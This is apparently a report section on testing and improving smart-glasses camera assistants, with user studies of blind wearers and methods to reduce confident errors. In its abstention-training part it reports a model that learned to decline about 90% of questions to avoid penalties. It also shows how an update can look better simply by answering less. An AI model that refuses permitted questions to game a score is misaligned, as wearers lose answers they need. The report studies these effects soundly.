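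People also phrase the same question differently. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked three older VLMs a simple question about an object's colour in eight wordings, such as "What color is this?" and "Can you tell me the color?" All eight answers agreed in 81.7% of cases on average. For text questions, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed up to 23% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse.

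Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four systems that answer questions about medical tissue images, rewording changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. If ten answers turn from right to wrong and ten others turn from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged even though 20 users have heard a different answer.

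For a product test, 100 randomly chosen questions, each with five repeats and five rewordings, would be a reasonable start. The repeats are needed to interpret the rewordings. If 10% of answers change when the wording stays the same and 12% change when it differs, the wording has little effect.

### The figures every report should give

The table lists the minimum a report should include. GPT-5's results on CRAG-MM's single questions are an example of how much even a careful report leaves out.

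| Figure | GPT-5 on CRAG-MM |
|---|---|
| System, date and access to search | GPT-5 with web search, 1–9 September 2025 |
| Margin of error at 95% confidence | At least 2 points, by calculation from the size of the public test set |
| Right, abstained and wrong, as shares of all questions | 62.7%, 6.8% and 30.5% |
| Coverage, with the share of wrong answers among those given | 93% and 33% |
| Score at a stated penalty | 32.2 at a penalty of 1; 1.7 at a penalty of 2 |
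| Wrong answers without any expression of doubt | Not reported |
| Results for poor pictures and little-known objects | Truthfulness score only |
| Results for unanswerable questions | Not reported |
| Changes over repeated and reworded questions | Not reported |
| Grader and its error rates | GPT-4o; fails about 9% of right answers and passes about 8% of wrong ones |

Results tables should list coverage and error rate in the same row. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not count lower coverage as a failure unless the error rate is reported with it, and a low error rate is just as hard to judge without the coverage. If the product gives its confidence as a number, the report should also include the calibration error and the Brier score.

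Improvements should be stated in percentage points. Kim and colleagues describe a 5.7-point rise in accuracy, from 31.2% to 36.9%, as an 18.3% gain.

A manufacturer that will publish only one row should choose the one with the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A buyer can use these to calculate both hallucination rates and the score at any penalty, but can't work out the three shares from a single hallucination rate, even a clearly defined one.

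## Testing with the people who wear the device

The harm from wrong answers depends on the wearer as well as on the assistant's shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose two people use an assistant that gets 10 of every 100 questions wrong. One notices five of the errors and acts on the other five. The other notices none and acts on all ten, making twice as many mistakes.

A fixed test set can't reveal that difference, because nobody in the test has to decide anything. It also can't show what people would ask if they chose the questions themselves. In their survey of smart glasses, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that accurate parts don't add up to a useful system if the answer arrives too late or an early error spreads into later steps. They recommend starting with laboratory measurements and benchmarks, then testing with deliberately introduced faults, and finally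 studying long-term use in the field.

A staged task with known errors is best for measuring what wearers do after a wrong answer. Diaries or logs collected for some weeks are best for finding out what wearers ask, and interviews are best for learning why.

### A staged task with known errors

In a staged task, people do something ordinary with the assistant's help, and the tester knows which answers are wrong. The Dutch authority's simulated situations differed in that its own testers played the wearers, so the results cover the assistant's replies but not what an ordinary owner would do with them.

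Suppose 20 people each unpack 20 tins and packets and set aside whatever is unsafe for a guest with a nut allergy. They ask the glasses about every item, and five of the 20 answers are wrong. In total, the group hears 100 wrong answers and 300 right ones. These results are invented:

| What the wearer did | After a wrong answer | After a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on it without checking | 48 | 225 |
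| Checked, then acted on it | 12 | 30 |
| Checked, then rejected it | 25 | 9 |
| Rejected it without checking | 15 | 36 |

The most important measure is the share of wrong answers the wearer acts on, here (48 + 12) ÷ 100 = 60%. The report should give it alongside the share of right answers the wearer acts on, here (225 + 30) ÷ 300 = 85%. Otherwise, a person who ignored every answer would score a perfect 0% despite getting no use from the glasses. The middle rows show that people caught 25 of the 37 wrong answers they checked, about two thirds.

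To estimate the share of questions that end in a wrong action, multiply the wrong-answer rate from a test set by the 60% of wrong answers that people act on. If the assistant is wrong on 8% of everyday questions, that share is 4.8%, or about one question in 21. Halving the proportion of wrong answers that people act on would reduce wrong actions as much as halving the number of wrong answers.

The tester can use either live or scripted answers. Live answers are realistic, but the errors come at unpredictable moments and each person hears different ones. In a laboratory trial of *VisionClaw* that used live answers, 12 people had the system turn a printed receipt into a note with the shop, the items and the total. The note was acceptable only 58% of the time, mainly because the system had trouble reading small print. Over four tasks, the success rate was 85.4% with VisionClaw and 97.9% when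 the glasses only answered questions and people did the rest by hand. With only 12 people, that difference could be chance, but it would make sense because someone who copies out a total has another opportunity to notice that it is wrong. One participant said users would always have to double-check.

Scripted answers let every participant hear the same errors, but testers may invent errors that are too obvious. A good compromise is to replay wrong answers that the assistant gave on the test set, about the same products and in the same voice.

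The share of errors is harder to choose. At a realistic 8%, each person would hear only one or two wrong answers, so the study would need far more people. At 25%, people soon become suspicious and probably look more careful than they would be at home. It helps to report responses to the first wrong answer separately, because people have not yet noticed the assistant making a mistake.

The test should include some errors that participants can catch and some that they can't. A blind participant can tell rice from spaghetti by shaking the packet, but two tins of soup feel the same. Using both kinds of error shows whether people check the device's answer when they can, and what they do otherwise. Participants should also have their own phones with them, as they would in their kitchens.

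"Acting" has to be something the tester can observe, such as which box the tin goes into, because people's accounts of their own caution are unreliable. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatic picture captions, four of which were completely wrong. Although the researchers had warned them that some captions would be wrong, the participants still believed many of the wrong ones. When a caption didn't fit the tweet, they tended to invent a story that connected the two.

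One woman said she trusted the captions only 50% and always asked her daughter about a picture before sharing it. She then came to a Hillary Clinton tweet about proving wrong those who say "our best days are behind us". According to the caption, the picture probably showed a man doing a skateboard trick at night. She decided the skateboarder must be an old man and said she would probably have just retweeted it. The photograph actually showed Clinton walking onto a stage, and the woman said her friends would have been annoyed at her for sharing politics. This comes close to evidence of acting on a wrong answer, but she only said what she would have done. The captions also came from software that is now about ten years old.

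The 100 wrong answers in the example came from only 20 people, and responses from the same person are related, just as several questions about one photo are. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.3, the 100 answers give about as much information as 45 unrelated ones, and the margin of error at 95% confidence grows from about 10 percentage points to 14.

The tester also has to keep participants safe. Nobody should eat anything because of a scripted answer, and everyone should hear the right answers before going home. People may take less care when nothing is at stake, so a small bonus for each correct decision is worth the money.

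### Diaries and logs over weeks

A log automatically records what people ask. In a diary study, participants also write down what they wanted and what they thought of the answer. Three recent studies followed people wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses: the log study of *VisionClaw*, a week-long study by Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) in *SpeechLess*, and a month-long study by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Conversational Successes and Breakdowns in Everyday Smart Glasses Use*. The diary study in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* followed blind and low-vision people who used a phone app.

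| Study | Participants | Length | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VisionClaw* | Four members of the research team | 5 to 19 active days each, February–March 2026 | 555 voice interactions |
| *SpeechLess* | Eight people, including researchers, engineers and students | Seven days, at least six hours a day | Daily notes and interviews |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two of the researchers | 7 May to 7 June 2025 | Diaries, conversation logs and weekly discussions |
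| *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* | 20 blind or low-vision people | Two weeks each, October–December 2024 | 551 entries with photos, conversations and ratings |

In the VisionClaw log, 39% of interactions used the camera. In one, a wearer asked what a line of people near a pier was for, and in another, a wearer asked the system to identify a rice cooker whose lid was stuck. Wearers looked things up in 30% of all interactions and shopped in 19%. The four wearers let the system handle minor tasks unsupervised, but they still checked purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen. Only 2% of interactions got no response, but finding out how many responses were right would require grading them.

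The SpeechLess study is most useful as evidence of the questions people don't ask. Six of its eight participants described routines that gave them little new to ask about beyond the weather, traffic and buses. Participants also kept quiet in libraries, lectures and offices even when they wanted help. Five were reluctant to say every question out loud, and six found it tiresome to keep repeating "Hey Meta". A test set drawn from logs will therefore lack the questions that people were too embarrassed to ask.

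One of the researchers in Zhu and colleagues' study decided not to ask a question for the same reason. He was holding a burrito in a shop and wanted to know whether he could microwave it, but there were people next to him, and the burrito had a label anyway. His embarrassment did no harm, since the label was probably more reliable than the assistant.

The two researchers also had many successes. The glasses helped one of them open a frozen jar, find the garlic in a shop and choose between two nearly identical parts for a cart. The most instructive failure came in Central Park, when the other researcher asked what kind of bird he was looking at and the assistant replied that no bird was visible in the image. He could see the bird, so he caught the error at once, but he couldn't tell what had caused it. He complained that the assistant could at least have hedged. Zhu and colleagues found that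 causes such as blur, or an object too small in the frame, were hard to diagnose without the conversation logs, and the wearer had usually given up before anyone checked them. Researchers who keep only the transcript of a study will also miss these causes.

We can learn little about the general public from these three studies. Six of the 14 people were studying their own use, and all three groups had more technical experience than most buyers. The studies are more useful for finding questions and situations to test than for estimating rates.

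The diary study of blind people is the best of the four on whether the answers were right. Each participant photographed something, heard a one-sentence description from GPT-4o and could then ask questions about it. The researchers graded the replies. They found no errors in 91.8% of the first descriptions, but the answers to the 549 follow-up questions that the pictures could answer were much worse:

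| Reply to a follow-up question | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 6.4% |
| Contained false information | 22.2% |
| Abstention | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question, or technical failure | 4.0% |

Replies to questions about text contained false information most often, at 34.6%. Many of these errors were small and hard to notice, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. A current model would probably make fewer of them.

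People's trust in the app averaged 3.76 out of 5. They chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 rated entries, typically after acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould, and the app said it had none, but a friend nearby saw the mould. The 26 low ratings can't be compared directly with the 122 replies that contained false information, because one entry can include several replies. Still, the gap suggests that many errors went unnoticed. The good first descriptions may have contributed, since people judge an assistant by its record. One participant gradually stopped checking because so many answers had turned out to be right.

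The study also shows which choices a tester has to make. The app sent a daily reminder, which encourages regular diary entries but also prompts questions that people wouldn't otherwise have asked. The researchers told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. This was responsible, but the diaries can't show what people would have done without that warning. After each use, the survey asked about satisfaction, trust, place, purpose, problems and other comments, but not about what the person did with the answer. A tester should add that question, and ask a day later whether the answer turned out to be right.

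Researchers need to plan for privacy from the start. About one entry in six contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial information. Smart glasses will also record bystanders, so participants need an easy way to delete an entry before any researcher opens it.

### Interviews

Interviews are inexpensive and can reveal reasons that logs don't contain, but like the journalists' tests, they miss errors that nobody noticed. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, describes a participant who caught a mistake in a measurement because he knew the subject, not because the system had signalled any doubt.

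Some people also notice a failure but blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that blind participants often blamed a bad answer on their own photography. "Garbage in, garbage out", one of them said. They usually couldn't tell whether the photo was bad or the assistant had given a bad answer to a good one. An interviewer who asks only "When did the assistant get something wrong?" will miss these cases, so it helps to also ask "When did you have to take the picture again?"

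Concrete examples make interviews more reliable. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues asked 26 blind people to send in three answers before the interview: one they were confident about, one they were unsure of and one they doubted. In the diary study, participants reopened their entries during the final interview. Either method is better than asking people how much they trust the assistant in general, as the woman with the skateboarder showed.

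### What blind and low-vision wearers gain

Blind people have the most to gain from a camera assistant, and the reviews and diaries contain many successes. In the diary study, a Paralympic athlete used the app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. An artist asked it how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person, and a man moving house used it to find the right boxes.

The recording artist Lachi, who is legally blind but has some sight, tried the Ray-Ban Meta glasses for Consumer Reports on trips around the United States. In *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, she describes the experience as positive overall. The glasses identified a car dashboard and read street signs as she walked or rode in a car, so she could follow the route. They would not read a licence plate, although they had read a sign at the same distance.

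At New Orleans airport, Lachi looked at a departure board that listed three flights to New York and asked for help finding her gate. The assistant picked one flight with complete confidence, and it happened to be hers. The answer would count as correct in a test set, but Lachi saw it as a failure because the assistant should have mentioned all three flights or asked which one she meant. She also kept using her cane, and often found it quicker to ask airline staff or other travellers than to ask the glasses.

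Kelley, a vision rehabilitation therapist with low vision, reviewed the same brand for the American Foundation for the Blind. Kelley found that the glasses seemed like magic with restaurant menus, because the assistant could pick out the desserts or the prices without reading the whole menu aloud. It was also handy for sorting the post. The assistant tended to summarise, which was a nuisance with longer documents, but asking it to read "every single word" usually worked.

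Positions were less reliable. Kelley asked about a lamp, and the assistant placed it slightly to the left when it was to the right of centre. Kelley still found the description useful, but warns against using the glasses to navigate or cross a street. In the diary study, nearly a third of replies about where things were contained false information. People's trust seems to match the risk here, since participants in *Say It My Way* generally trusted answers about location less than other answers.

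Kelley's review also shows why blind and low-vision people should take part in any test of these glasses. The camera is on the left of the frame, so Kelley's pictures often cut off something on the right, and a few included the brim of a hat. A sighted tester who looks straight at each object will rarely take such pictures.

### How blind people check an answer

Sighted wearers can often just look again, but blind people have developed other checks. Alharbi and colleagues describe most of them, and the table adds a few from the other studies.

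| Check | Example | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | An app suggested ice pops; the pack felt like three corn cobs | Works for familiar shapes, not for doses or dates |
| Sound | Shaking a tin to tell beans from corn | Needs experience with the product |
| Smell | Judging whether fruit is ripe | Can't reveal a trace of nuts |
| Own knowledge | An app named brands that a familiar bar didn't sell | Least useful in unfamiliar places |
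| Asking again | Asking for a colour a couple of times | Takes time; a stable error comes back |
| A second app | One app described a clock, the other a hat | May leave the person no wiser |
| Trying it out | Calling a phone extension that the app had read, and reaching a colleague | Too risky for a medicine |
| A sighted person | Asking a driver what colour a shirt is | Waiting, asking a favour, loss of privacy |

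A sighted person is usually the best check on a label or a stain, and people turn to one when accuracy matters most. Ray-Ban Meta wearers can call a volunteer through Be My Eyes or a trained agent through Aira, which charges for the service. But a volunteer is a stranger, and the wearer may need help with something private, such as a bank statement. One participant in a study by Alharbi and colleagues asked his father where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that the app would read the amount due without capturing the account number.

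A second app is quicker and more private, but it can make the same mistake as the first. Apps that use the same underlying model are the least useful pair for this reason. Suppose two apps each misidentify 10 of 100 products. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one product on average, so an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. But if eight of these errors are the same in both apps, they will agree on 96 products and be wrong about eight of them. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 8% of the time, hardly better than the 10% for one app alone.

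In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) built a prototype that collects three image descriptions from each of three models and summarises where the nine agree and differ. They tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people. With the prototype, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description, and all but one preferred to have the variations.

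This is strong evidence that people miss many errors when they hear only one description, but weaker evidence that the prototype would work on glasses. Participants used a screen reader to go through the text, whereas a wearer in a shop would have to listen to a summary of disagreements about every tin. The variations also made people rate the descriptions as less reliable in general. As in the nut-allergy example, the benefit depends on how many correct claims people reject along with the wrong ones.

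People often check answers more carefully when more is at stake. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* would always double-check a medicine, and people in *Say It My Way* compared apps when accuracy was important but readily accepted answers about minor things. This saves a lot of effort, but it fails when a question only seems minor, as with the mouldy cheese.

Challenging the assistant's answer is not a reliable way to check it either. Two of Alharbi and colleagues' participants challenged the same app, and neither reply contained any new evidence about the picture. One asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, and the app kept calling it a hiking pole. The other said that a phone extension was wrong, and the app apologised.

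### Whether a doubtful description is better than none

Blind people disagree about what an assistant should do when it may be wrong. One of the Twitter users in MacLeod and colleagues' study wanted "more information that could be wrong", because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. The woman who misread Clinton's tweet preferred less information if it was reliable.

Some people want an answer even if it may be wrong, and poor answers have sometimes helped. A man in the diary study asked about the buttons above his aeroplane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it gave him a first idea of the layout, and he thought this kind of access could be life-changing. Without an answer, a person may have to find someone to ask, show a stranger a private letter or do without the information. Lachi wanted descriptions of people's gender and race, which the assistant withheld, because they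 would have helped her find a friend in a crowd.

The argument for declining to answer is that people stop looking once they hear a plausible wrong answer. Someone who hears "100 milligrams" probably won't ask a pharmacist, as they would if the assistant had said "I can't read the dose." One error can also make the rest of a description hard to trust, since the listener can't tell which parts are accurate.

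Most of the evidence suggests that people can't judge for themselves whether to trust an answer when they hear only one, stated confidently. The man who wanted more information had trusted the captions until the researchers described the pictures, and was then surprised by how wrong the captions could be. He still wanted more information afterward. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind people caught only about half of the errors in object recognition. A warning may help a little. In an online experiment with 100 people, MacLeod and colleagues found that stressing the chance of error made people somewhat more suspicious of captions that didn't fit the tweet.

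Complaints about refusals are weaker evidence than they seem that an assistant should answer everything. In the diary study, most of the app's refusals to read text were about privacy, and they were inconsistent. The app read out one person's salary letter in full but refused to read another's post. When text was illegible, it tended to guess. Participants were therefore mostly annoyed at not getting information that the model could have given them, which doesn't show that they would also resent being told "I can't read this, please turn the tin".

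Whether the assistant should give an approximate answer also depends on the question. For layouts and general descriptions, an approximate answer seems better than none. If the assistant puts a lamp on the wrong side of the room, the wearer still knows there is a lamp and can reach out and find it. Silence is safer for doses, allergens and anything else that must be exact and that the wearer can't check. An answer that gives half the correct dose isn't useful, and the wearer can't correct it by touch.

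In a direct test, the same blind participants would use two versions of an assistant for a few weeks each, in random order. One version would always answer, and the other would decline to answer when its confidence was low. The researchers would count wrong actions, calls for help and abandoned tasks. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't be enough, because people may be satisfied with a wrong answer until they find out it was wrong.

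## Reducing confident errors and checking the fix

An assistant that declines more questions will mislead its wearer less often, but the wearer also gets fewer answers. Developers can also improve the picture, search for more information, check a draft answer before the assistant speaks it, or have the assistant ask the wearer a question. Each remedy addresses a different cause of error. A sharper picture, for example, won't help a model that calls a haworthia an aloe even in a close-up.

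### A better picture

The easiest remedy is for the wearer to move closer, which the assistant can suggest. GLIMPSE, the text-reading system that Ramachandran and colleagues built at Meta, detects blur from the glasses' motion sensors and the camera's exposure time, and skips the blurred frames. It can also label frames for the language model as blurry, upside down, cropped or badly lit. With that information, an assistant could say "Hold still and try again" instead of guessing. Developers have to allow such requests. The instructions printed in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions for Proactive Visual Interpretations* (2025), for example, let the model ask a blind user for a new picture from a different angle.

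A second picture takes a few seconds, and a blind wearer may not know which way to turn a packet. For small print, a sighted wearer may do better with a phone. In *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025), a picture from an iPhone 14 Pro was easier to read than one from Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

Software can get a similar effect by cropping the picture and enlarging the crop. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, gave three small open models pictures shrunk to about a seventeenth of their original pixel count, then added a sharp crop of the part that held the answer. On a test about small objects, the models' accuracy rose from 48–59% to 91–95%.

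Many of the corrected answers didn't need the extra sharpness. Enlarging the coarse patch that the model had already received corrected 47–73% of the errors that the sharp crop had corrected, while enlarging a random patch corrected only 1–3%. This is probably because an enlarged object covers more of the encoder's squares, and so gets more codes, even if it is no sharper. Printed text needed the sharp original most often, so a system that reads labels should crop the original file before shrinking it.

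These results show what an ideal crop can do, because the researchers already knew where to look. When the models had to find the right region themselves in the reduced picture, they covered it for only 19–62% of questions.

Sending the whole picture at a higher resolution is not a safe substitute. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested whether 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, could find every copy of a small object in a picture. On large architectural drawings, GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode lowered its score from 0.89 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed symbols and false finds. Splitting a picture into pieces worked better as long as no piece was shrunk. For objects less than one and a half squares wide, such splits raised the share found by 10 to 46 percentage points on average. Splits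 that shrank the objects usually lowered that share. Of the 3,398 pictures, 2,769 were controlled test images and only 150 were natural images, so the gains may differ for photographs from glasses.

Doubling an object's width in the picture to show more detail takes four times as many squares. With squares of 32 pixels a side, a full 12-megapixel picture needs about 11,900 of them. A crop of 600 by 600 pixels around the food tin needs about 350 and shows the tin just as sharply.

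Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, trained a model to look at a small picture first and request sharp crops only when it needs them. Across six tests with documents and general pictures, it scored 80.3%, compared with 80.5% for the same kind of model given full-size pictures, while processing 36% as much image data. The training penalised a missed crop more heavily than an unnecessary one, which is also the right priority for a wearer who can't check the answer.

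Battery use depends partly on how many pictures the glasses send. Ramachandran and colleagues found that going from 12 to 3 megapixels at 30 frames a second cut power use by 17%, and that also dropping to 2 frames a second brought the total reduction to 51%. One sharp photograph per question should therefore use far less power than continuous sharp video. If the glasses crop the photograph themselves, they can also keep sharp images of bystanders off the server.

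*Hawkeye* (2026) tested cropping on images taken with Ray-Ban Meta glasses from about 40 centimetres away in dim indoor light. A remote server read the text in the crops. The developers hand-picked the published comparisons from cases where their model did better than the one it was built on, so the comparisons show that the approach can work on these glasses, but not how often it does.

### Searching only when it helps

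Retrieval can supply facts that the model never learned, but it can also bring in the wrong ones. *SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 2,422 questions, each about a different photograph. Of the photographs, 1,368 came from RayNeo glasses, 797 from Xiaomi glasses and 257 from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. About a third of the questions need more than one step of reasoning or search.

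When Jiang and colleagues added a simple image search to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy fell from 32.8% to 19.5%. With a simple text search instead, it fell to 16.4%. Llama 3.2 11B also got worse with either search.

The simple image search used the whole photograph. In a picture from glasses, the object in question often fills only a small part of the frame, so the search may return matches for the table, the wall or something else in view. The simple text search used the wearer's exact question, but a question like "Where is the company that makes this based?" is useless as a search query because it doesn't name the object.

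The model then had to answer with irrelevant web pages in its input. Adding the image search lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 28.7% on questions that needed no search, and from 25.7% to 11.8% even on questions that did need an image search.

Jiang and colleagues built an agent called SuperLens to avoid these problems. Suppose a wearer looks at a coffee machine on a crowded counter and asks where its manufacturer is based. SuperLens first identifies the question's subject area and picks instructions written for that area. If the model can answer from its own knowledge, it does so without searching. Otherwise, an object detector crops the picture to the coffee machine, and another step splits the question into "What make is this?" and "Where is that company based?" SuperLens searches with the crop and the two short questions, retrieves up to five pages per search and extracts their text. It discards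 passages that score poorly for relevance and gives the ten best to the model.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search | 32.8% |
| Image search every time, whole picture | 19.5% |
| Image and text search every time, object located and question split | 32.0% |
| Image search when needed, whole picture | 36.6% |
| Image search when needed, object located | 42.6% |
| Full SuperLens | 44.1% |

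Deciding whether to search made the biggest difference. When the system located the object and split the question, searching every time was no better than never searching, but searching only when needed added 12 points. Locating the object added 6 points when the system used image search alone. In the full system, it added less than 1 point, within the margin of error, perhaps because the text search often found the same facts.

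SuperLens scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (43.0%) and GPT-4o (41.9%), which are much larger but had no search. Jin and colleagues' tool-using agent reached 45.5% on the same questions in November 2026. More than half of the answers still failed, and Jiang and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how many of SuperLens's failures were confident errors and how many were abstentions.

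Searching also lengthens the wearer's wait, by almost nine seconds in JOVE-ICE's voice test. If another company runs the search engine, it receives information about part of the wearer's surroundings. A system that searches only when necessary reduces both the delay and the amount of information shared.

### Checking before speaking

An assistant can also test its draft answer and stay silent if the answer fails. For example, if a wearer holds up the bottle of pomegranate molasses and asks how much sugar is in it, the assistant would give a figure only if it passed the test. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that came third in one of the three tasks of the 2025 CRAG-MM competition.

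1. A small language model answers two yes-or-no questions about the request. Does it need information from outside the picture? Does it depend on current events? Here the answers are yes and no.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.2 11B, describes the picture in one sentence, concentrating on what matters for the question. The system searches for related material, scores each paragraph for relevance and keeps at most three.
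3. The same model answers twice, once with the paragraphs and once without.
4. The model compares its two answers. If one is about molasses and the other about soy sauce, the assistant says "I don't know".
5. If the answers agree, the model checks the one that used the paragraphs against the picture and the retrieved text. It then splits the question into parts, marks each part as supported or unsupported, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. A fact that appears in neither the picture nor the text should get 0.
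6. The assistant speaks only if the score is at least 0.9. If the search found nothing useful, the score must be 1.0.

The published percentages correspond to a test of 104 questions:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 | 62 | 16 | 70% |
| Model with simple search | 29 | 65 | 10 | 69% |
| Full checking system | 15 | 3 | 86 | 17% |

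Checking removed nearly all of the wrong answers, but it also removed 11 of the 26 right ones and left 83% of the questions unanswered. Of the 18 answers that remained, 3 were wrong. That 17% error rate is a rough figure because the sample is so small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 39%. Chen and colleagues had added the fifth step because the comparison alone made the system withhold too many answers. Without that step, the system answered only five questions, all of them correctly.

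The design's main weakness is that one model writes both answers and then judges them. If its encoder produces nearly the same code for molasses and soy sauce, the model may identify molasses as soy sauce in both answers and then approve them. Checking one phone app against another has the same problem if they share a model. A checker built on a different model should catch more of these errors, but the competition's hardware had no room for a second large model.

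The system runs a model six times to answer a question like this one, compared with once for a plain assistant. The competition allowed ten seconds per answer. That is a long wait for someone in a shop, so a product might use the full check only for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as those about doses or allergens.

### Training the model to abstain

A model can also learn during training when to decline, so it needs no separate checker. The team that won the competition's first task did this with Llama 3.2 11B, as Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*.

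The smaller model first learned to imitate examples written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. GPT-4.1 received each question with its correct answer and decided whether the question was answerable. If it was, GPT-4.1 wrote out the reasoning and the answer. Otherwise, it wrote a refusal with a reason.

The next step was reinforcement learning with the competition's own scoring, which subtracted as many points for a wrong answer as it added for a right one. The model was wrong so often at the start that declining nearly every question was the easiest way to stop losing points, and its abstention rate rose to about 90%. Zhang and colleagues call this a "reward black hole".

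They avoided it by introducing the questions in stages, an approach called curriculum learning. In the first stage, the model trained only on questions that GPT-4.1 could answer, so trying usually worked. The second stage had equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the third had about two hard questions for every easy one, as in the competition.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
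|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 71.8% | 8.5% | 78% |
| After imitating GPT-4.1 | 26.2% | 50.1% | 23.7% | 66% |
| Rewards without stages | 5.9% | 3.2% | 90.9% | 35% |
| Rewards in stages | 19.0% | 9.7% | 71.3% | 34% |
| Rewards in stages, with web search | 28.2% | 13.1% | 58.7% | 32% |

The last three versions are about equally reliable when they answer. Training in stages raised coverage from 9% to 29%, and adding the search raised it to 41%. Comparing wrong-answer rates alone would favor the version trained without stages, because it rarely answers.

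The team also tried image search but dropped it. Even with hand-cropped pictures, the results were so noisy that the model sometimes did better without them. This matches what happened with simple search on SuperGlasses.

Training adds little delay for the wearer beyond the time the model takes to write out its reasoning, but it leaves more questions unanswered. The penalty used in training also sets how confident the model must be before it answers, and a buyer can't retrain the model to change that. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, which is suitable for a quiz but too low for identifying medicines. A manufacturer that sells one assistant for both uses should add a stricter rule for dangerous questions.

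### Asking a question or offering two names

Sometimes the assistant lacks only a detail that the wearer could supply. In *AQuA*, Jang and Kim (2026) sorted 3,600 test questions about ordinary photographs by the kind of reply that would help. The assistant should answer directly if the meaning is clear, cover each object if two or three could be meant, and ask which one if there are many.

Without special instructions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each asked a question in fewer than 1% of the cases that called for one. When the instructions described the options, the rates rose to 5% and 30% respectively. A model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on similar examples, asked in 86% of these cases and chose the right kind of reply for 86% of all the questions. However, asking at the right times didn't make the small model better at recognising things, and about 19% of its replies contained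 something that didn't match the picture, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

Asking a question usually helped. In 100 cases where a question was the right reply, the trained model answered correctly 80% of the time after a one-sentence hint. GPT-5 wrote the hints, and a real wearer might give less clear ones.

Asking a clarifying question every time works poorly. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, trained one part of a system to decide whether to ask and another to write the question. On a mixed set of clear and unclear questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 34.5% correctly with this system, 20.5% when it always asked and 8.3% when it decided for itself without training. The first clarifying question brought most of the benefit, and further ones sometimes made the answers worse.

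The trained system still asked for clarification too often. It caught about 80% of the unclear questions, but nearly half of its requests concerned questions that were already clear. Each unnecessary request adds another exchange for the wearer, perhaps aloud in a quiet shop. GPT-4o also played the user in this experiment and could see the picture, whereas a blind wearer often can't say which of five pots they mean.

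Glasses with an eye tracker might not need to ask which object the wearer means. *IRIS* (2026) uses people's eye movements to work out which of two mugs a question is about. Eye tracking requires extra hardware, and a record of what the wearer looks at is sensitive data.

When the doubt is about an object's name, offering two names can help. In the invented mushroom example, "chanterelle" had a 40% chance of being right, while "a chanterelle or a false chanterelle" had a 75% chance. But the second answer still leaves out the poisonous jack-o'-lantern, which had a 25% chance. An assistant that offers candidates should therefore include any dangerous lookalike that is reasonably likely, even if it ranks third.

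### Telling an improvement from silence

All of these remedies can lower the wrong-answer rate, but so can an assistant that simply says less. Suppose a tester puts the same 200 questions to an assistant before and after an update. These results are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 90 |
| Wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Abstained | 40 | 80 |
| Coverage | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong-answer rate | 20% | 15% |
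| Wrong among answers given | 25% | 25% |

The updated assistant answers less often, but its answers are no more reliable. Replacing a random quarter of the old answers with "I don't know" would, on average, have produced the same figures, including the one the manufacturer could truthfully advertise, a quarter fewer wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues' results pass this check. After the first stage of training with web search, their model answered 94.4% of questions, getting 34.9% of all questions right and 59.5% wrong. After the second stage, it answered 64%. If it had simply declined more questions at random, it would have got 23.7% right and 40.3% wrong, but it got 33.8% right and 30.2% wrong. The second stage therefore removed about half of the wrong answers and very few of the right ones.

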